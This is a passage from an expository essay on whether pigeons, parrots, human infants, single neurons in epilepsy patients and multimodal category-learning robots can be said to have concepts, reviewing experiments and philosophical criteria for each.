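1. Pigeons learn to choose a large circle when they see a red light or a vertical line, and a small circle when they see a green light or a horizontal line.
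2. They learn to choose a blue light after red and a white light after green.
3. The experimenter shows them the lines again, this time with the blue and white lights to choose from.

The pigeons tend to choose blue after the vertical line and white after the horizontal one, though nobody has taught them to. The red light and the vertical line don't look alike and shared only a correct answer in the first stage, yet what the pigeons later learned about one carried over to the other. Doing the opposite of what they remembered wouldn't have helped.

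This ability has limits. Jitsumori and colleagues used repeated reversals to train four pigeons on two sets of dot patterns, each containing patterns A, B, C and D. The pigeons learned that A went with B, C with D, A with C, and B with D. Only two of them also linked an untrained pair (A with D or B with C), and each linked only one.

Pigeons can meet Lea's criterion by association. This doesn't rule out their having concepts, since in Barsalou's model a person's stored categories also consist of links that get stronger with use. Urcuioli points out that people, too, group cars, boats and bicycles by what they do, since they look so different. But people know more about vehicles than that they belong together, and can work out that an unfamiliar machine is a vehicle. Vaughan's pigeons had no way to tell which set a 41st tree belonged to. Pigeons that sort photographs of people, by contrast,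 can classify new pictures. Placing new members in a group and passing new information between its members therefore seem to be separate abilities.

Shared associations may also explain behaviour that looks like sudden insight. In *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, pigeons learned to steer a figure through a portal to a green spot in a touchscreen game. When a banana replaced the spot, they used the portal immediately. They had received the same reward for reaching either target, so the two may have become equivalent for them.

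### Recognising a thing as something

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, argue that the tree and person experiments don't show that pigeons have concepts, though they don't rule it out. They compare the pigeons to someone who has learned to pick out distributors, a part of a car's ignition system, by their shape, and who needn't know what a distributor does. Someone who knows could recognise a distributor with a completely different shape, and reject some things that only look like one. Allen and Hauser say that both people can recognise distributors, but only the second can recognise something *as* a distributor.

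They give ants as another example. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, but they will also carry out a living ant daubed with oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. Normally only dead ants smell of it, so the ants do recognise dead ants. But they don't recognise them as dead, because they respond only to the smell.

Allen and Hauser propose two testable signs that an animal has a concept. The animal can pick up information through various senses or cues and use it in a range of situations, and it can change what it treats as evidence. For example, people used to take a missing pulse as proof of death, but now that they know about resuscitation, they take it only as a sign of death.

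Allen and Hauser also describe a possible experiment with vervet monkeys, whose mothers recognise their own infants' distress calls. After an infant died, researchers would play a recording of its call from a hidden speaker. If the mother searched, she might think that her infant was only missing. If she ignored the call within days of the death, too soon to have gradually unlearned her response, she might have understood that the infant was gone for good. Allen and Hauser admit that a lack of response would be hard to interpret, since she might not have heard the call.

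Allen later suggested a different test, described in Battaglino's *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje* (2013). On this test, it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it can tell Xs from other things, notice some of its own mistakes, and improve as a result. Vaughan's pigeons improved, but they learned of their mistakes when no food came.

In *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007), the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used a parrot to show what an animal with concepts would be like. As Battaglino explains, they set four conditions for having conceptual representations:

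1. The animal can identify an object as distinct from its properties.
2. It can represent other properties of the same object.
3. Its representations are fairly stable and don't depend on the immediate stimulus, so it can use them in different contexts.
4. It has at least a small network of related concepts. To have the concept of red, it must represent red as a colour, as opposed to a shape or a material.

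The parrot was Alex, an African Grey that Irene Pepperberg studied for about 30 years. Shown a green, round object, Alex could answer "green" if she asked what colour it was, or "round" if she asked what shape. He was right about 80 percent of the time. Since he could give different answers about the same object, the sight of it alone couldn't have determined his answer. Newen and Bartels concluded that Alex met all four conditions.

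Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, also reports a harder test. She showed Alex two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. He was right about three times in four with familiar objects and slightly more often with unfamiliar ones, compared with the one in three expected by guessing.

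By these standards, the early pigeon experiments show very little. A pigeon that pecks at pictures of people gives one response to one kind of picture, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it connects people with anything else.

But the third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Alex had the object in front of him, and the question only changed which of its properties he reported. Thinking about green things when there are none around is a different ability, and it is the fourth of the six criteria for concepts. A pigeon could probably also learn to sort the same objects by colour under one light and by shape under another. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how*, which builds on Newen and Bartels's account, tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the extra signal stand for a category, and not merely switch the animal from one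 habit to another. The two are hard to tell apart by watching an animal, but Alex's success with unfamiliar objects is some evidence that the questions stood for categories, because he could hardly have had a separate habit for each object.

Pigeons can also learn what "same" means after training with many pictures. Goodman describes an experiment by Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright in which pigeons had to report whether two pictures were identical. After training with only eight pictures, the pigeons failed with new ones, so they had probably memorised the pairs. As Katz and Wright repeatedly doubled the number of training pictures, the pigeons' accuracy on new pictures rose, and from 256 pictures onwards it matched their accuracy on the training pictures. Monkeys reached this point at 128. Identical pictures count as the same whatever they show, so the pigeons couldn't have relied on how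 much the new pictures resembled ones they remembered.

Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Donald Davidson argued that an animal can't have beliefs or other thoughts without language, since having a belief requires understanding that one might be wrong. Alasdair MacIntyre replied that animals constantly correct their beliefs by looking again. Quilty-Dunn, by contrast, thinks Newen and Bartels require too much. In his view, concepts are representations of a certain sort, and having one doesn't require any particular ability, including the ability to think about things that aren't there. A pigeon could then have a concept and fail every test. The tests would still be useful evidence of concepts, but they wouldn't define them.

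*Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch and colleagues, 2023), a review of bird research, lists how concepts emerge from categories as an open question. Human babies are a good place to look for an answer, because the evidence suggests that they first sort things by appearance and later acquire concepts.

### Giving the dog a drink

Young babies can sort photographs about as well as pigeons, and need much less training. In 1993, Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and Stacey Rosenkrantz showed three- and four-month-olds photographs of different cats, then a new cat next to a dog. Babies prefer to look at new things, and these babies looked longer at the dog.

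Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough doubted that looking times reveal concepts. In experiments they published the same year, they gave small toys to babies between 7 and 11 months old and measured how long the babies examined each one. Babies who had handled several toys from one category examined a toy from another for longer if they noticed the difference. They distinguished animals from vehicles, and the older ones distinguished birds from aeroplanes, though all the toys had outstretched wings. But they didn't distinguish dogs from rabbits or fish. This was surprising, since much younger babies can tell dogs from cats in photographs.

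In 1996, Mandler and McDonough used imitation to find out what 14-month-olds thought animals and vehicles could do. An experimenter gave a toy dog a drink from a cup, for example, and then handed the baby the cup with two other toys, another animal and a vehicle. The babies usually gave the drink to the animal. They also put animals, but not vehicles, to bed, and used a key on vehicles but not animals. They did the same with unfamiliar animals and vehicles. McDonough and Mandler later found this pattern at 9 and 11 months.

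Mandler and McDonough tested whether the babies just preferred toys of the same kind as the one in the demonstration. They demonstrated actions that suit both animals and vehicles, such as washing something or taking it into a building, and the babies were then willing to use either. The babies' choice of toy depended on the action, so they seem to have known something about which actions go with which things.

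This resembles Lea's test, with a demonstration instead of a reward. The babies learned something about a dog and applied it to other animals. They needed far less practice than Vaughan's pigeons, but they had already had months to learn about drinking.

Mandler explained these results by distinguishing two kinds of category. A perceptual category records what things look like. In her account, babies form these automatically and can use them to tell a dog from a cat or a rabbit before they have any idea what these animals are. A conceptual category records what kind of thing something is. Babies form these by attending to what things do and redescribing it in a simpler form, a process she called perceptual meaning analysis. For example, a baby might notice that some things start moving by themselves and others move only when pushed, which would give the baby a crude first concept of an animal.

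Mandler also argued that concepts, unlike perceptual categories, let babies think about things that aren't present. In 1995 she and McDonough reported that 11-month-olds could copy a short sequence of actions a day after watching it. This is better evidence of thinking without the stimulus than Alex's answers, since the babies had to recall what the experimenter had done. But a baby could remember one event without having a general concept of anything in it.

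The weak point of the imitation experiments is that animals look alike, with faces and legs, while most vehicles have wheels. In 1998, David Rakison and George Butterworth showed that toddlers used such parts to sort toys. When the researchers put wheels on toy animals and legs on toy vehicles, 14- and 18-month-olds no longer sorted them into animals and vehicles. A baby in the imitation experiments might likewise give a drink to anything with a mouth. Mandler could answer that a baby who knows that mouths are for drinking already knows more than what things look like.

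### Whether concepts need a process of their own

Quinn and Eimas accepted that babies eventually acquire concepts, but saw no need for a second process to produce them. On their view, a concept is a perceptual category that has accumulated a lot of information. A baby's representation of animals starts with visible features such as faces and fur. She then adds how animals move, what sounds they make and, later, what people tell her about them. The representation becomes less tied to appearance, but she learns all of it in the same way, through her senses and language.

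Their own results show how much babies can learn from appearance alone. Babies who had seen a series of cats treated a dog as new, but babies who had seen a series of dogs did not reliably treat a cat as new, probably because dogs vary so much in looks that most cats fall within their range. In 2004, Robert French, Denis Mareschal and colleagues, including Quinn, chose pictures in which the cats were more varied than the dogs, and the effect reversed.

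Babies group animals together before they separate dogs from rabbits, and Mandler took this as a sign of meaning analysis. But in a study by Quinn and Mark Johnson (2000), two-month-olds who had only looked at pictures distinguished mammals from furniture but not cats from other mammals. Babies at this age are unlikely to have analysed what mammals do, and the pictures didn't move. Learning from appearance may therefore also produce broad groups before narrow ones, though this doesn't show that it does so in the toy experiments, where the babies were months older.

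Recent studies have looked at many categories at once. Céline Spriet, Liuba Papeo and colleagues (2022) showed pairs of pictures from eight categories to babies aged 4, 10 and 19 months. They measured how different the two pictures in a pair seemed to a baby by the difference in looking time between them. At four months, the babies mostly looked at whatever stood out visually. By ten months, their looking reflected the difference between living and non-living things. By 19 months, it reflected finer distinctions and more closely matched how the adult visual cortex responds to the same categories.

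Differences between categories can appear in the brain well before they appear in behaviour. Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues scanned more than a hundred awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures, and found that activity in their visual areas already differed by category. This partly supports Quinn and Eimas, because babies have rich categories long before they can have learned much about what the things in them do. But Mandler never denied that babies form perceptual categories early. The babies did not have to do anything with the pictures in either study, so neither study can show when a category starts to support inferences.

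The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky also thinks that concepts grow out of perceptual grouping, but he explains the change differently. In a 2010 paper, he proposed two ways of learning. One picks up features that regularly occur together and works early in life. It is enough for learning a category like cats, whose members share many features. The other selects the few features that matter and ignores the rest. It depends on the prefrontal cortex, which matures slowly, so young children struggle with categories whose members look different from one another. This second process is a gradually improving ability to control attention, whereas Mandler's meaning analysis is already at work in the first year.

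Sloutsky, Heidi Kloos and Anna Fisher (2007) gave four- and five-year-olds a test similar to Lea's. The children learned to sort made-up creatures by a rule that had little to do with the creatures' overall appearance. The researchers then told them that one creature had a hidden property and asked which other creature had it too. The children could still sort the creatures correctly, but they chose the one that looked similar over the one from the same category.

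Children of about the same age can do better with real animals. In a 1986 study by Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman, four-year-olds learned one fact about a flamingo and another about a bat, and were then asked which was true of a blackbird that looked more like the bat. Most chose the flamingo's fact, because the experimenter had called both the flamingo and the blackbird birds. Gelman and Markman took this to mean that young children already expect members of a kind to share hidden properties. Sloutsky and Fisher argued that for a young child, a shared name is just another feature that makes two things more alike. But the children in the 2007 study had only just learned their categories, while the four-year-olds had been hearing about birds for most of their lives, so the results may also differ because the four-year-olds knew more about the categories they were tested on.

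## Brain cells that respond to one person in any setting

Researchers can record single brain cells in a few hospital patients. Some of these cells respond to one person in very different photographs, and a few also respond to the person's name. Researchers call them concept cells, and they are the most direct physical evidence for a representation that stays the same across contexts.

The patients have epilepsy that drugs don't control. To find where the seizures start, surgeons insert electrodes deep into the brain and leave them in for 7 to 10 days. Each electrode can have a bundle of nine very thin wires at its tip, eight of which pick up the electrical spikes of nearby cells. Software sorts the spikes by shape to tell the cells apart, though some of the "units" it identifies are mixtures of several cells. The doctors choose the sites for medical reasons only, and the sites are often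 in the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the temporal lobes that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is needed for remembering events.

### Seven photographs of an actress

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight such patients. In the first session they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones made any of the cells respond. Later they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had drawn a response. A cell counted as responding to a person only if its firing distinguished that person's pictures from the others better than it distinguished any of 99 random sets of pictures.

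Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 passed this test. Among these, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food. One cell in the hippocampus responded to seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of the other 80 pictures. A cell in another patient responded to the actress Halle Berry, including a drawing of her, photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. It didn't respond to other people dressed as Catwoman.

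A third unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient thought that both buildings were the Opera House. The patient presumably confused them because they look alike, so the unit's response may have depended only on the buildings' looks and not on what the patient believed.

Names are better evidence, since a written name looks nothing like a face. Eight of the 132 units responded to both pictures and a name, though the researchers didn't test names in three of the 21 sessions. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a follow-up from 2009 that added spoken names. One cell responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her name, both written and spoken. It also responded, but more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

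Researchers have only about half an hour per session, which is too short to find everything a cell responds to. Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledged this, and thought that each cell probably responds to more than one thing, because otherwise they would hardly ever have found a picture that activated it. If a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, the chance that 94 pictures include any particular one is less than 1 in 100. Yet more than one unit in eight responded to something, although the researchers had improved their odds by asking patients about their interests. They therefore claimed that a cell responds to few things, but to very different pictures of each, and not that the brain has one cell for each person. Showing more pictures could reveal that a cell responds to many things, but one cell would still have responded to seven different photographs of Aniston.

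Some researchers think appearance explains more of these responses than the 2005 study suggests. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, propose that cells in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces with similar features, so a cell might respond to two actresses because they look alike. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) extends the idea to objects, with recordings from 3,173 cells.

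In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026), Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that Cao's group showed each face only once and used a lenient standard for counting a response. They add that the cells took over 400 milliseconds to respond to a face, much longer than it takes to see one. The strongest evidence against an explanation based on appearance alone is that some cells respond to names, though most of the 132 units in the 2005 study didn't.

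### One person in two stories

The Aniston cell didn't respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, so the rest of the picture mattered even in the most famous case. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), including Quian Quiroga, tested the effect of context more systematically in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*.

For each session, the researchers chose two people (or sometimes places), at least one of which had made a cell fire, and wrote two short stories about each. Each story had four pictures, one each for the time, place, person and event, and each picture came with a sentence. In one story, the patient is travelling at Christmas, ends up at the Iguazu waterfalls and spots the actor Jackie Chan, who says that he likes the patient's shirt. After going through all four stories, the patients saw only the picture for the time, such as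 Christmas, and had to tell the rest from memory. They did this 10 to 15 times.

The researchers recorded 737 units in nine patients. Of these, 33 responded more to one person or place than to the other. Only one of those 33, and none of the remaining 704, responded differently to the two stories about the same person or place. Because too little data can hide a difference, the researchers also tested whether the responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent, and in at least 95 percent of cases they were.

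They also trained a program to work out from all the units in a session which of the four stories the patient was following, and it was right 39 percent of the time. A separate version that only named the person or place was right 84 percent of the time. Naming the person or place that accurately and then guessing between the two stories would be right 42 percent of the time, so the program got no information about the story itself from the cells.

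The same cells were active when the patients told the stories from memory. Of 22 units the researchers could test this way, 16 responded more to one person than the other, and the firing rose before the patient said the name. No picture of the person was on the screen, so this is good evidence that the cells are active when people think about something that isn't there. The result also addresses one weakness of the design, that both stories about a person used the same photograph.

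But the stories didn't require patients to use different knowledge about Jackie Chan. Barsalou's sentences about roofs changed which property of a roof was relevant, whereas patients could picture the same Jackie Chan at a waterfall or in a restaurant. A harder test would give people a reason to think about the same thing in different ways.

### The same picture after different questions

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at the University of Bonn, reported in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. Each trial began with a question, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?" The patient then saw two pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that better fitted the question. Each session used five questions and four pictures.

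The researchers recorded 3,109 units in 16 patients, and 597 of them responded to particular pictures. One responded to a biscuit whatever the question was. The question had no reliable overall effect on 524 of the 597. The other 73 were among 200 units that responded to the question. One of these 200 responded to every picture after the question "Older?" The response depended on a particular combination of picture and question in only 50 units, one of which responded to a train only after "Brighter?"

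Bausch and colleagues propose that people remember a thing in its context when the two kinds of cell fire together. They found that picture cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before question cells in the hippocampus. This pattern was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and was still there afterwards. But the evidence is thin, because only six sessions with four patients had both kinds of cell in the right places, and only three of those sessions, with two patients, showed the pattern when taken individually.

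In the hippocampus, the question affected 37 of the 174 picture cells, or 21 percent, while Rey's group had found an effect of the story in only one cell out of 33. One reason may be that Bausch's experiment could detect smaller effects, since each picture appeared after each question about 30 times. The questions may also have affected the cells more than the stories did. But the question could affect a cell without changing what it responded to. One cell, for example, responded only to a hamburger, but more strongly after "Last seen in real life?" than after other questions.

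One objection in the referees' comments (*Peer Review File*) is that a question like "Bigger?" is a goal that directs attention to certain features of the picture, which is an unusual meaning of "context". Bausch and colleagues answer that the question cells already distinguished between the questions before any picture appeared. They call the questions "interactive" context, meaning context that changes how people process a thing. According to the University of Bonn (2026), nobody has yet tested whether the brain handles background context, such as the room a person is in, in the same way.

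The other objection is that the researchers chose pictures that cells had responded to in an earlier screening without questions, which might favour cells that are unaffected by questions. The researchers reply in the published paper that the cells' responses carried over from the screening to the experiment, which supports the idea that they don't depend on context. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the screening would probably have missed a cell that responded to a picture only after one particular question, and the picture might never have made it into the experiment.

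### Cells that respond to a single event

In rats, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings change. Researchers think this helps an animal keep similar experiences apart, a process called pattern separation. If the human hippocampus works the same way, it should have cells that respond to particular events as well as cells that respond to particular people.

In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) reported cells that responded to particular memories. Sixteen patients saw a picture of an animal with two other pictures, of famous faces or places, and made up a vivid story connecting them. Later they saw only the animal and had to remember the other two pictures. Of 585 units in the hippocampus, 136 fired unusually strongly both when a patient made up a particular story and when the patient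 remembered it, and 117 of these did so for only one story. The researchers had left out cells that responded to the animal as soon as it appeared. In a second experiment, they also checked which cells responded to each picture on its own, and still found 38 such units out of 216.

The count of 136 units isn't a good estimate of how common these cells are, because each cell had many chances to qualify, one for each story. Some would have passed by chance alone, though reliably fewer than 136. The researchers also couldn't show that such cells were rarer for stories the patients later forgot.

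Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that each story came up only once in each phase, so nobody knows how reliable the responses are. They also suggest that a patient may have thought of the same thing both times. Someone who connects a fox with the Tower of Pisa might imagine the fox eating a pizza. A cell for pizza would then fire both when she makes up the story and when she remembers it, so it would look like a cell for that event. Checking the cell's response to the fox and the tower wouldn't reveal the mistake. Kolibius and colleagues defend the single repetition by arguing that people experience an event only once, and that remembering it again can change the memory.

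Neither experiment included two stories about the same person, as Rey's did. Kolibius and colleagues also say their cells don't rule out concept cells. A hippocampus with both kinds of cell would fit both groups' results, although Rey's group should then have found a few event cells among its 737 units.

More recent evidence also suggests that the human brain separates similar memories. Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues (2026), in *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus*, recorded 3,506 cells while 97 patients tried to recognise pictures they had seen before. Patients mistook some new pictures for similar ones they had seen, but certain cells responded differently to the new pictures than to the old ones. This shows that some cells can distinguish between similar pictures even when the patient can't, but not that a cell that responds to one person changes its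 response from one event to another.

### Individuals and classes

Most of the cells that passed the 2005 test responded to an individual person, whereas concepts such as apple or bird cover many things. A cell that responds to a new photograph of Aniston generalises across pictures of one woman. Someone with a concept of birds can also apply it to a bird they have never seen before.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga largely accept this. They say the cells don't represent the fact that Aniston is an actress or a woman. When a cell responds to several people, the link often seems to come from the patient's own experience. A cell that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with her in the series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded both to an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* Researchers can also create such links.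 After a patient has learned to pair two pictures, a cell that responded to one may start responding to the other within hours. In this respect the cells resemble the pigeons that connected a red light with a vertical line because both had required the same answer.

On this view, knowledge of classes is mainly in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. But Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) found in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* that the medial temporal lobe also contains information about classes. They showed 25 patients 100 pictures from ten categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, and recorded 4,917 units. Many cells responded to only one picture. The researchers then trained a program on the activity of all the cells together, using half of the pictures in each category. The program sorted the other half into the right categories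 far better than chance, and was most accurate with cells in the amygdala. The activity for fruit was similar to that for other food, and the activity for birds was similar to that for insects and wild animals, although the program had to learn only the ten categories.

In the hippocampus, the pattern also separated natural things from man-made ones almost perfectly. But the patients had to say whether each thing was natural or man-made, so the cells may have reflected the answer the patients were about to give. That task can't explain why the pattern differed between birds and fruit, since both are natural.

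### Whether the cells contain knowledge

Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe concept cells as pointers to details stored in the neocortex. In the earlier *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues likewise argue that the cells tend to lack information about how things look or sound, and that a full memory needs both the cells and the neocortex.

If the cells are pointers, they are closer to word-like concepts than to bodies of information. A cell could then respond the same way to Jackie Chan in two stories while the patient thinks of his fighting in one and his jokes in the other. Machery and Barsalou disagree about which information comes to mind, so even a cell that always responded to him the same way wouldn't settle their dispute.

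*Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* (2022) argues that the cells represent factual knowledge rather than events, because a cell responds to anything that brings its preferred person or thing to mind, regardless of when or where. Defenders of concept cells disagree, and see them as the building blocks from which the hippocampus assembles memories of events. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) supports their view. After patients had learned a story, the cells for the people and things in it became active again during deep sleep. But the cells didn't fire in the order of the story, and they had already responded to those people and things before the patients heard it.

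Brain damage also helps test where knowledge is stored. In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories of events, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he did about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge, apart from subtle problems that researchers later attributed to damage outside the region. People with semantic dementia, whose damage is mainly at the front of the temporal lobes, gradually lose their knowledge of what things are while their memory for events stays relatively good. If a concept is a body of knowledge, most of it must therefore survive without concept cells.

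## Robots and networks that group objects without labels

Researchers must infer what a firing cell in a patient's brain contributes to her knowledge, but they can read every number a robot has stored. They can therefore see exactly what information the robot has when it groups objects, and ask what it would still need to have a concept of them.

### How a robot forms a category

Tomoaki Nakamura, Takayuki Nagai and colleagues built robots that sort household objects without being told which ones belong together. Their method, multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation (MLDA), adapts a program that sorts documents by topic. That program ignores word order and finds words that tend to appear in the same documents, such as "goal" and "referee". MLDA treats each object as a document, the robot's sensor readings as the words, and the topics it finds as categories of object.

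In *Online Object Categorization Using Multimodal Information Autonomously Acquired by a Mobile Robot*, Araki, Nakamura and colleagues describe a robot that puts an object on a small table held in its other hand and takes 36 pictures of it from different sides. The robot also squeezes the object five times with fingers that carry 162 pressure sensors, and shakes it to record the sound. Software then turns the readings into codes, using 500 for sight, 50 for sound and 15 for touch, and counts how often each code occurs, so each object is represented by three lists of counts.

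MLDA assumes that these counts came about in a particular way, which *SERKET* (2017), a later paper on the same kind of model, sets out:

1. Each object gets a mixture of categories, θ, such as 80 percent rattle and 20 percent soft toy.
2. For each piece of sensory information about the object, the process picks a category *z* from that mixture.
3. It then picks the piece of information itself from the codes that are typical of that category in that sense. The rattle category, for example, makes rattling noises and hard surfaces likely.

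Real objects don't come about like this, but the robot can work backwards from the counts to the categories that would best explain them. It gives every piece of information a category at random, then revisits the pieces one by one. The chance that a piece from object *j* goes into category *k* is proportional to

$$(N_{kj}+\alpha)\times\frac{N_{mwk}+\pi}{N_{mk}+W\pi}$$

$N_{kj}$ is the number of the object's other pieces already in category *k*. Of the $N_{mk}$ pieces from the same sense in that category, $N_{mwk}$ have the same code. *W* is the number of possible codes, and α and π are constants that keep every probability above zero. A piece therefore tends to go where the rest of its object is and where similar pieces have gone.

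Suppose the piece is a rattling noise, and that eight of the object's other pieces are in category 1 and two are in category 2. The same noise accounts for nine of the 20 sounds in category 1 and one of the 20 in category 2. With both constants set to 1, the scores for categories 1 and 2 are 9 × 10/70 and 3 × 2/70, so the noise goes into category 1 with a probability of .94. The robot repeats this for all its data until the assignments settle.

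### Predicting a sound from a picture

Once it has categories, the robot can predict what one sense would report from what another reports. In simplified form, the prediction is

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{sight})=\sum_{z}P(\text{sound}\mid z)\,P(z\mid\text{sight})$$

Suppose a robot estimates from a toy's appearance that it is a rattle with probability .8 and some other toy with probability .2. Rattles make a sound with probability .9 and other toys with probability .1. Before touching the toy, the robot estimates the probability of a sound as .8 × .9 + .2 × .1 = .74. If it shakes the toy and hears nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the toy is a rattle from .8 to .31.

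In this formula, the toy's look affects the expected sound only through the category. A rattle has a .9 chance of making a sound whether it is red or blue. If context means the other features of an item, as it did in the nine-card experiment, the robot's knowledge about each category is context-independent by design. The people who sorted those cards seemed to work differently, since how strongly one feature counted as evidence depended on the others.

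### Fifty household objects

Araki and colleagues tested their robot with 50 objects, including spray cans, plastic bottles, cookies and plush toys. For comparison, they asked nine people to sort the same objects into between eight and 14 groups. The people agreed most when they made 11 groups, so the researchers set the robot to form 11 as well, which meant it didn't have to work out how many categories there were. They counted its answers as correct when they matched the people's most common grouping.

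Volunteers also described the objects, and the robot treated the words as a fourth sense. The words brought its categories much closer to human ones. It sorted about 70 percent of the objects correctly when it had words for only five, and 90.8 percent when it had words for 35. Without enough words, it tended to group shampoo with plastic bottles, because they made similar sounds, and balls of yarn with plush toys, because they felt alike.

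The robot then had to describe 11 objects that were new to it, one from each category, after looking at them, squeezing them and shaking them. At best, 79.4 percent of the words it produced were suitable. When it mistook a noodle container for a spray can, it wrongly predicted "hard" but still correctly predicted "sound". It had particular trouble with words like "red", because red things appear in many of its categories. Araki and colleagues suggest that the robot would need a separate category of red objects, so it would have to sort the same objects in more than one way at once.

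*SERKET* gave the robot information about what people do with objects. A camera system recorded a person's movements as they poured from, drank from, threw or otherwise handled the objects, and one program learned categories of objects and movements together. It classified 72 percent of the objects correctly when it learned the two separately and 94 percent when it learned them together. It still grouped shampoo with salad dressing, because people pour both, and confused rattles with soft toys, because they looked similar and the person threw both. A robot that confused them would also predict the wrong sound for a rattle.

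Five of the ten movements went with only one kind of object, which makes the rise to 94 percent less impressive. For example, people wiped only with floor cleaner and drank only from plastic bottles, so those movements were almost as good as labels.

In another experiment in the same paper, the robot wasn't told where one spoken word ended and the next began. It produced several possible versions of what it had heard and favoured those that fitted what it saw, heard and felt. This raised its accuracy in recognising speech from 64 to 74 percent and in classifying objects from 80 to 94 percent, although it ran some words together, as in "bottleof". According to Taniguchi and colleagues, a robot of this kind learned about 70 suitable words from one user in a month.

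### Why prediction across the senses should make a concept

The 2018 survey by Taniguchi's group calls prediction across the senses a crucial function of a concept, based on the theory in Barsalou's *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999). According to this theory, when someone perceives an apple, attention selects parts of the experience, such as its red colour or its sweetness, and the brain stores them in long-term memory. The brain can later partly reactivate the same sensory areas. Memories of the same thing gradually form what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can produce endless different simulations of it. On this view, someone who sees an apple and expects its taste is rerunning part of an earlier experience, and the concept is what makes this possible.

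The rival view is that the mind translates perception into amodal symbols, which resemble the things they stand for no more than the word "chair" resembles a chair. Barsalou objects that nobody has explained how the translation works, or how such symbols are linked to the things they stand for. Connecting the symbol for a dog to stored perceptions of dogs would not help, he says, because those perceptions could then represent dogs without the symbol.

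Taniguchi and colleagues favour Barsalou's theory and treat robots that form categories from their own senses as a working model of it. They describe concepts as dynamic on Barsalou's theory, and as more or less static knowledge in long-term memory on the rival amodal theories. However, their own definition also requires a concept to be context-independent and held in long-term memory, which they associate with amodal theories. The two parts of the definition are compatible if the simulator stays the same while its simulations vary. This is the same distinction between stored knowledge and its use as in the skunk and roof examples.

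MLDA probably doesn't fit Barsalou's theory as neatly as the survey suggests. The model identifies each category only by a number, and because learning starts at random, rattles might be category 3 in one run and category 7 in the next. Barsalou considers the inner units of many neural networks amodal because their random starting values likewise make their relation to perception arbitrary. To the related complaint that their models contain discrete symbols, Taniguchi and colleagues reply that the robot's state is a continuous spread of probability over the categories, but this doesn't remove the arbitrariness. A better defence is that the predictions come from the tables attached to each number, not from the number itself, and those tables use the codes of the robot's own sensors.

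Prediction also can't show which kind of theory is right, because a plain list with the entry "rattle: makes a sound, .9" would give the same .74.

### One grouping with two names

Araki and colleagues call the robot's groupings "object concepts". They describe these as generalised perceptual information together with words, and see the ability to predict an object's unobserved properties as a basis for true understanding. The 2018 survey shares two authors with their paper, Nagai and Naoto Iwahashi, but uses MLDA as an example of how an agent forms *categories*. Under the survey's definition, the robot lacks the semantic essence of the category in a form that someone could put into words.

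The robot may be able to meet this requirement. Anyone who reads its table for rattles can report that they usually make a noise when someone shakes them. The 500 visual codes are harder to put into words, but most people couldn't say exactly how they recognise a rattle by sight either.

The survey's other mark of a category is that it rests on examples, and this fits Araki's robot even less well. The robot learns from one object at a time and can discard each object's data after updating its counts. It also scales down the old counts a little each time, because a forgetting rate of 10 percent worked better than none. This leaves a general summary with no examples in it. In one comparison, with words for all 39 training objects, this version classified 92 percent of the objects correctly, while a version that kept all the data classified every object correctly.

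Conversely, an agent can predict across the senses from examples alone. If it remembers 50 toys and their sounds, it can find the ones that look most like a new toy and average their sounds, just as Nosofsky's formula adds up similarities. So the ability that the survey treats as the mark of a concept requires only what the survey calls a category.

In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) found that stored examples can be a better basis for using a word than an average of them. Artificial agents learned invented words such as "slithy" and "vorpal" from a few photographs per word. Some agents averaged a word's examples into a single prototype, and others kept every example. The agents then had to name new photographs and pick out a photograph that fitted a given word. On the second task, the agents that kept every example consistently did better, by the widest margin for words that covered two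 related kinds of thing.

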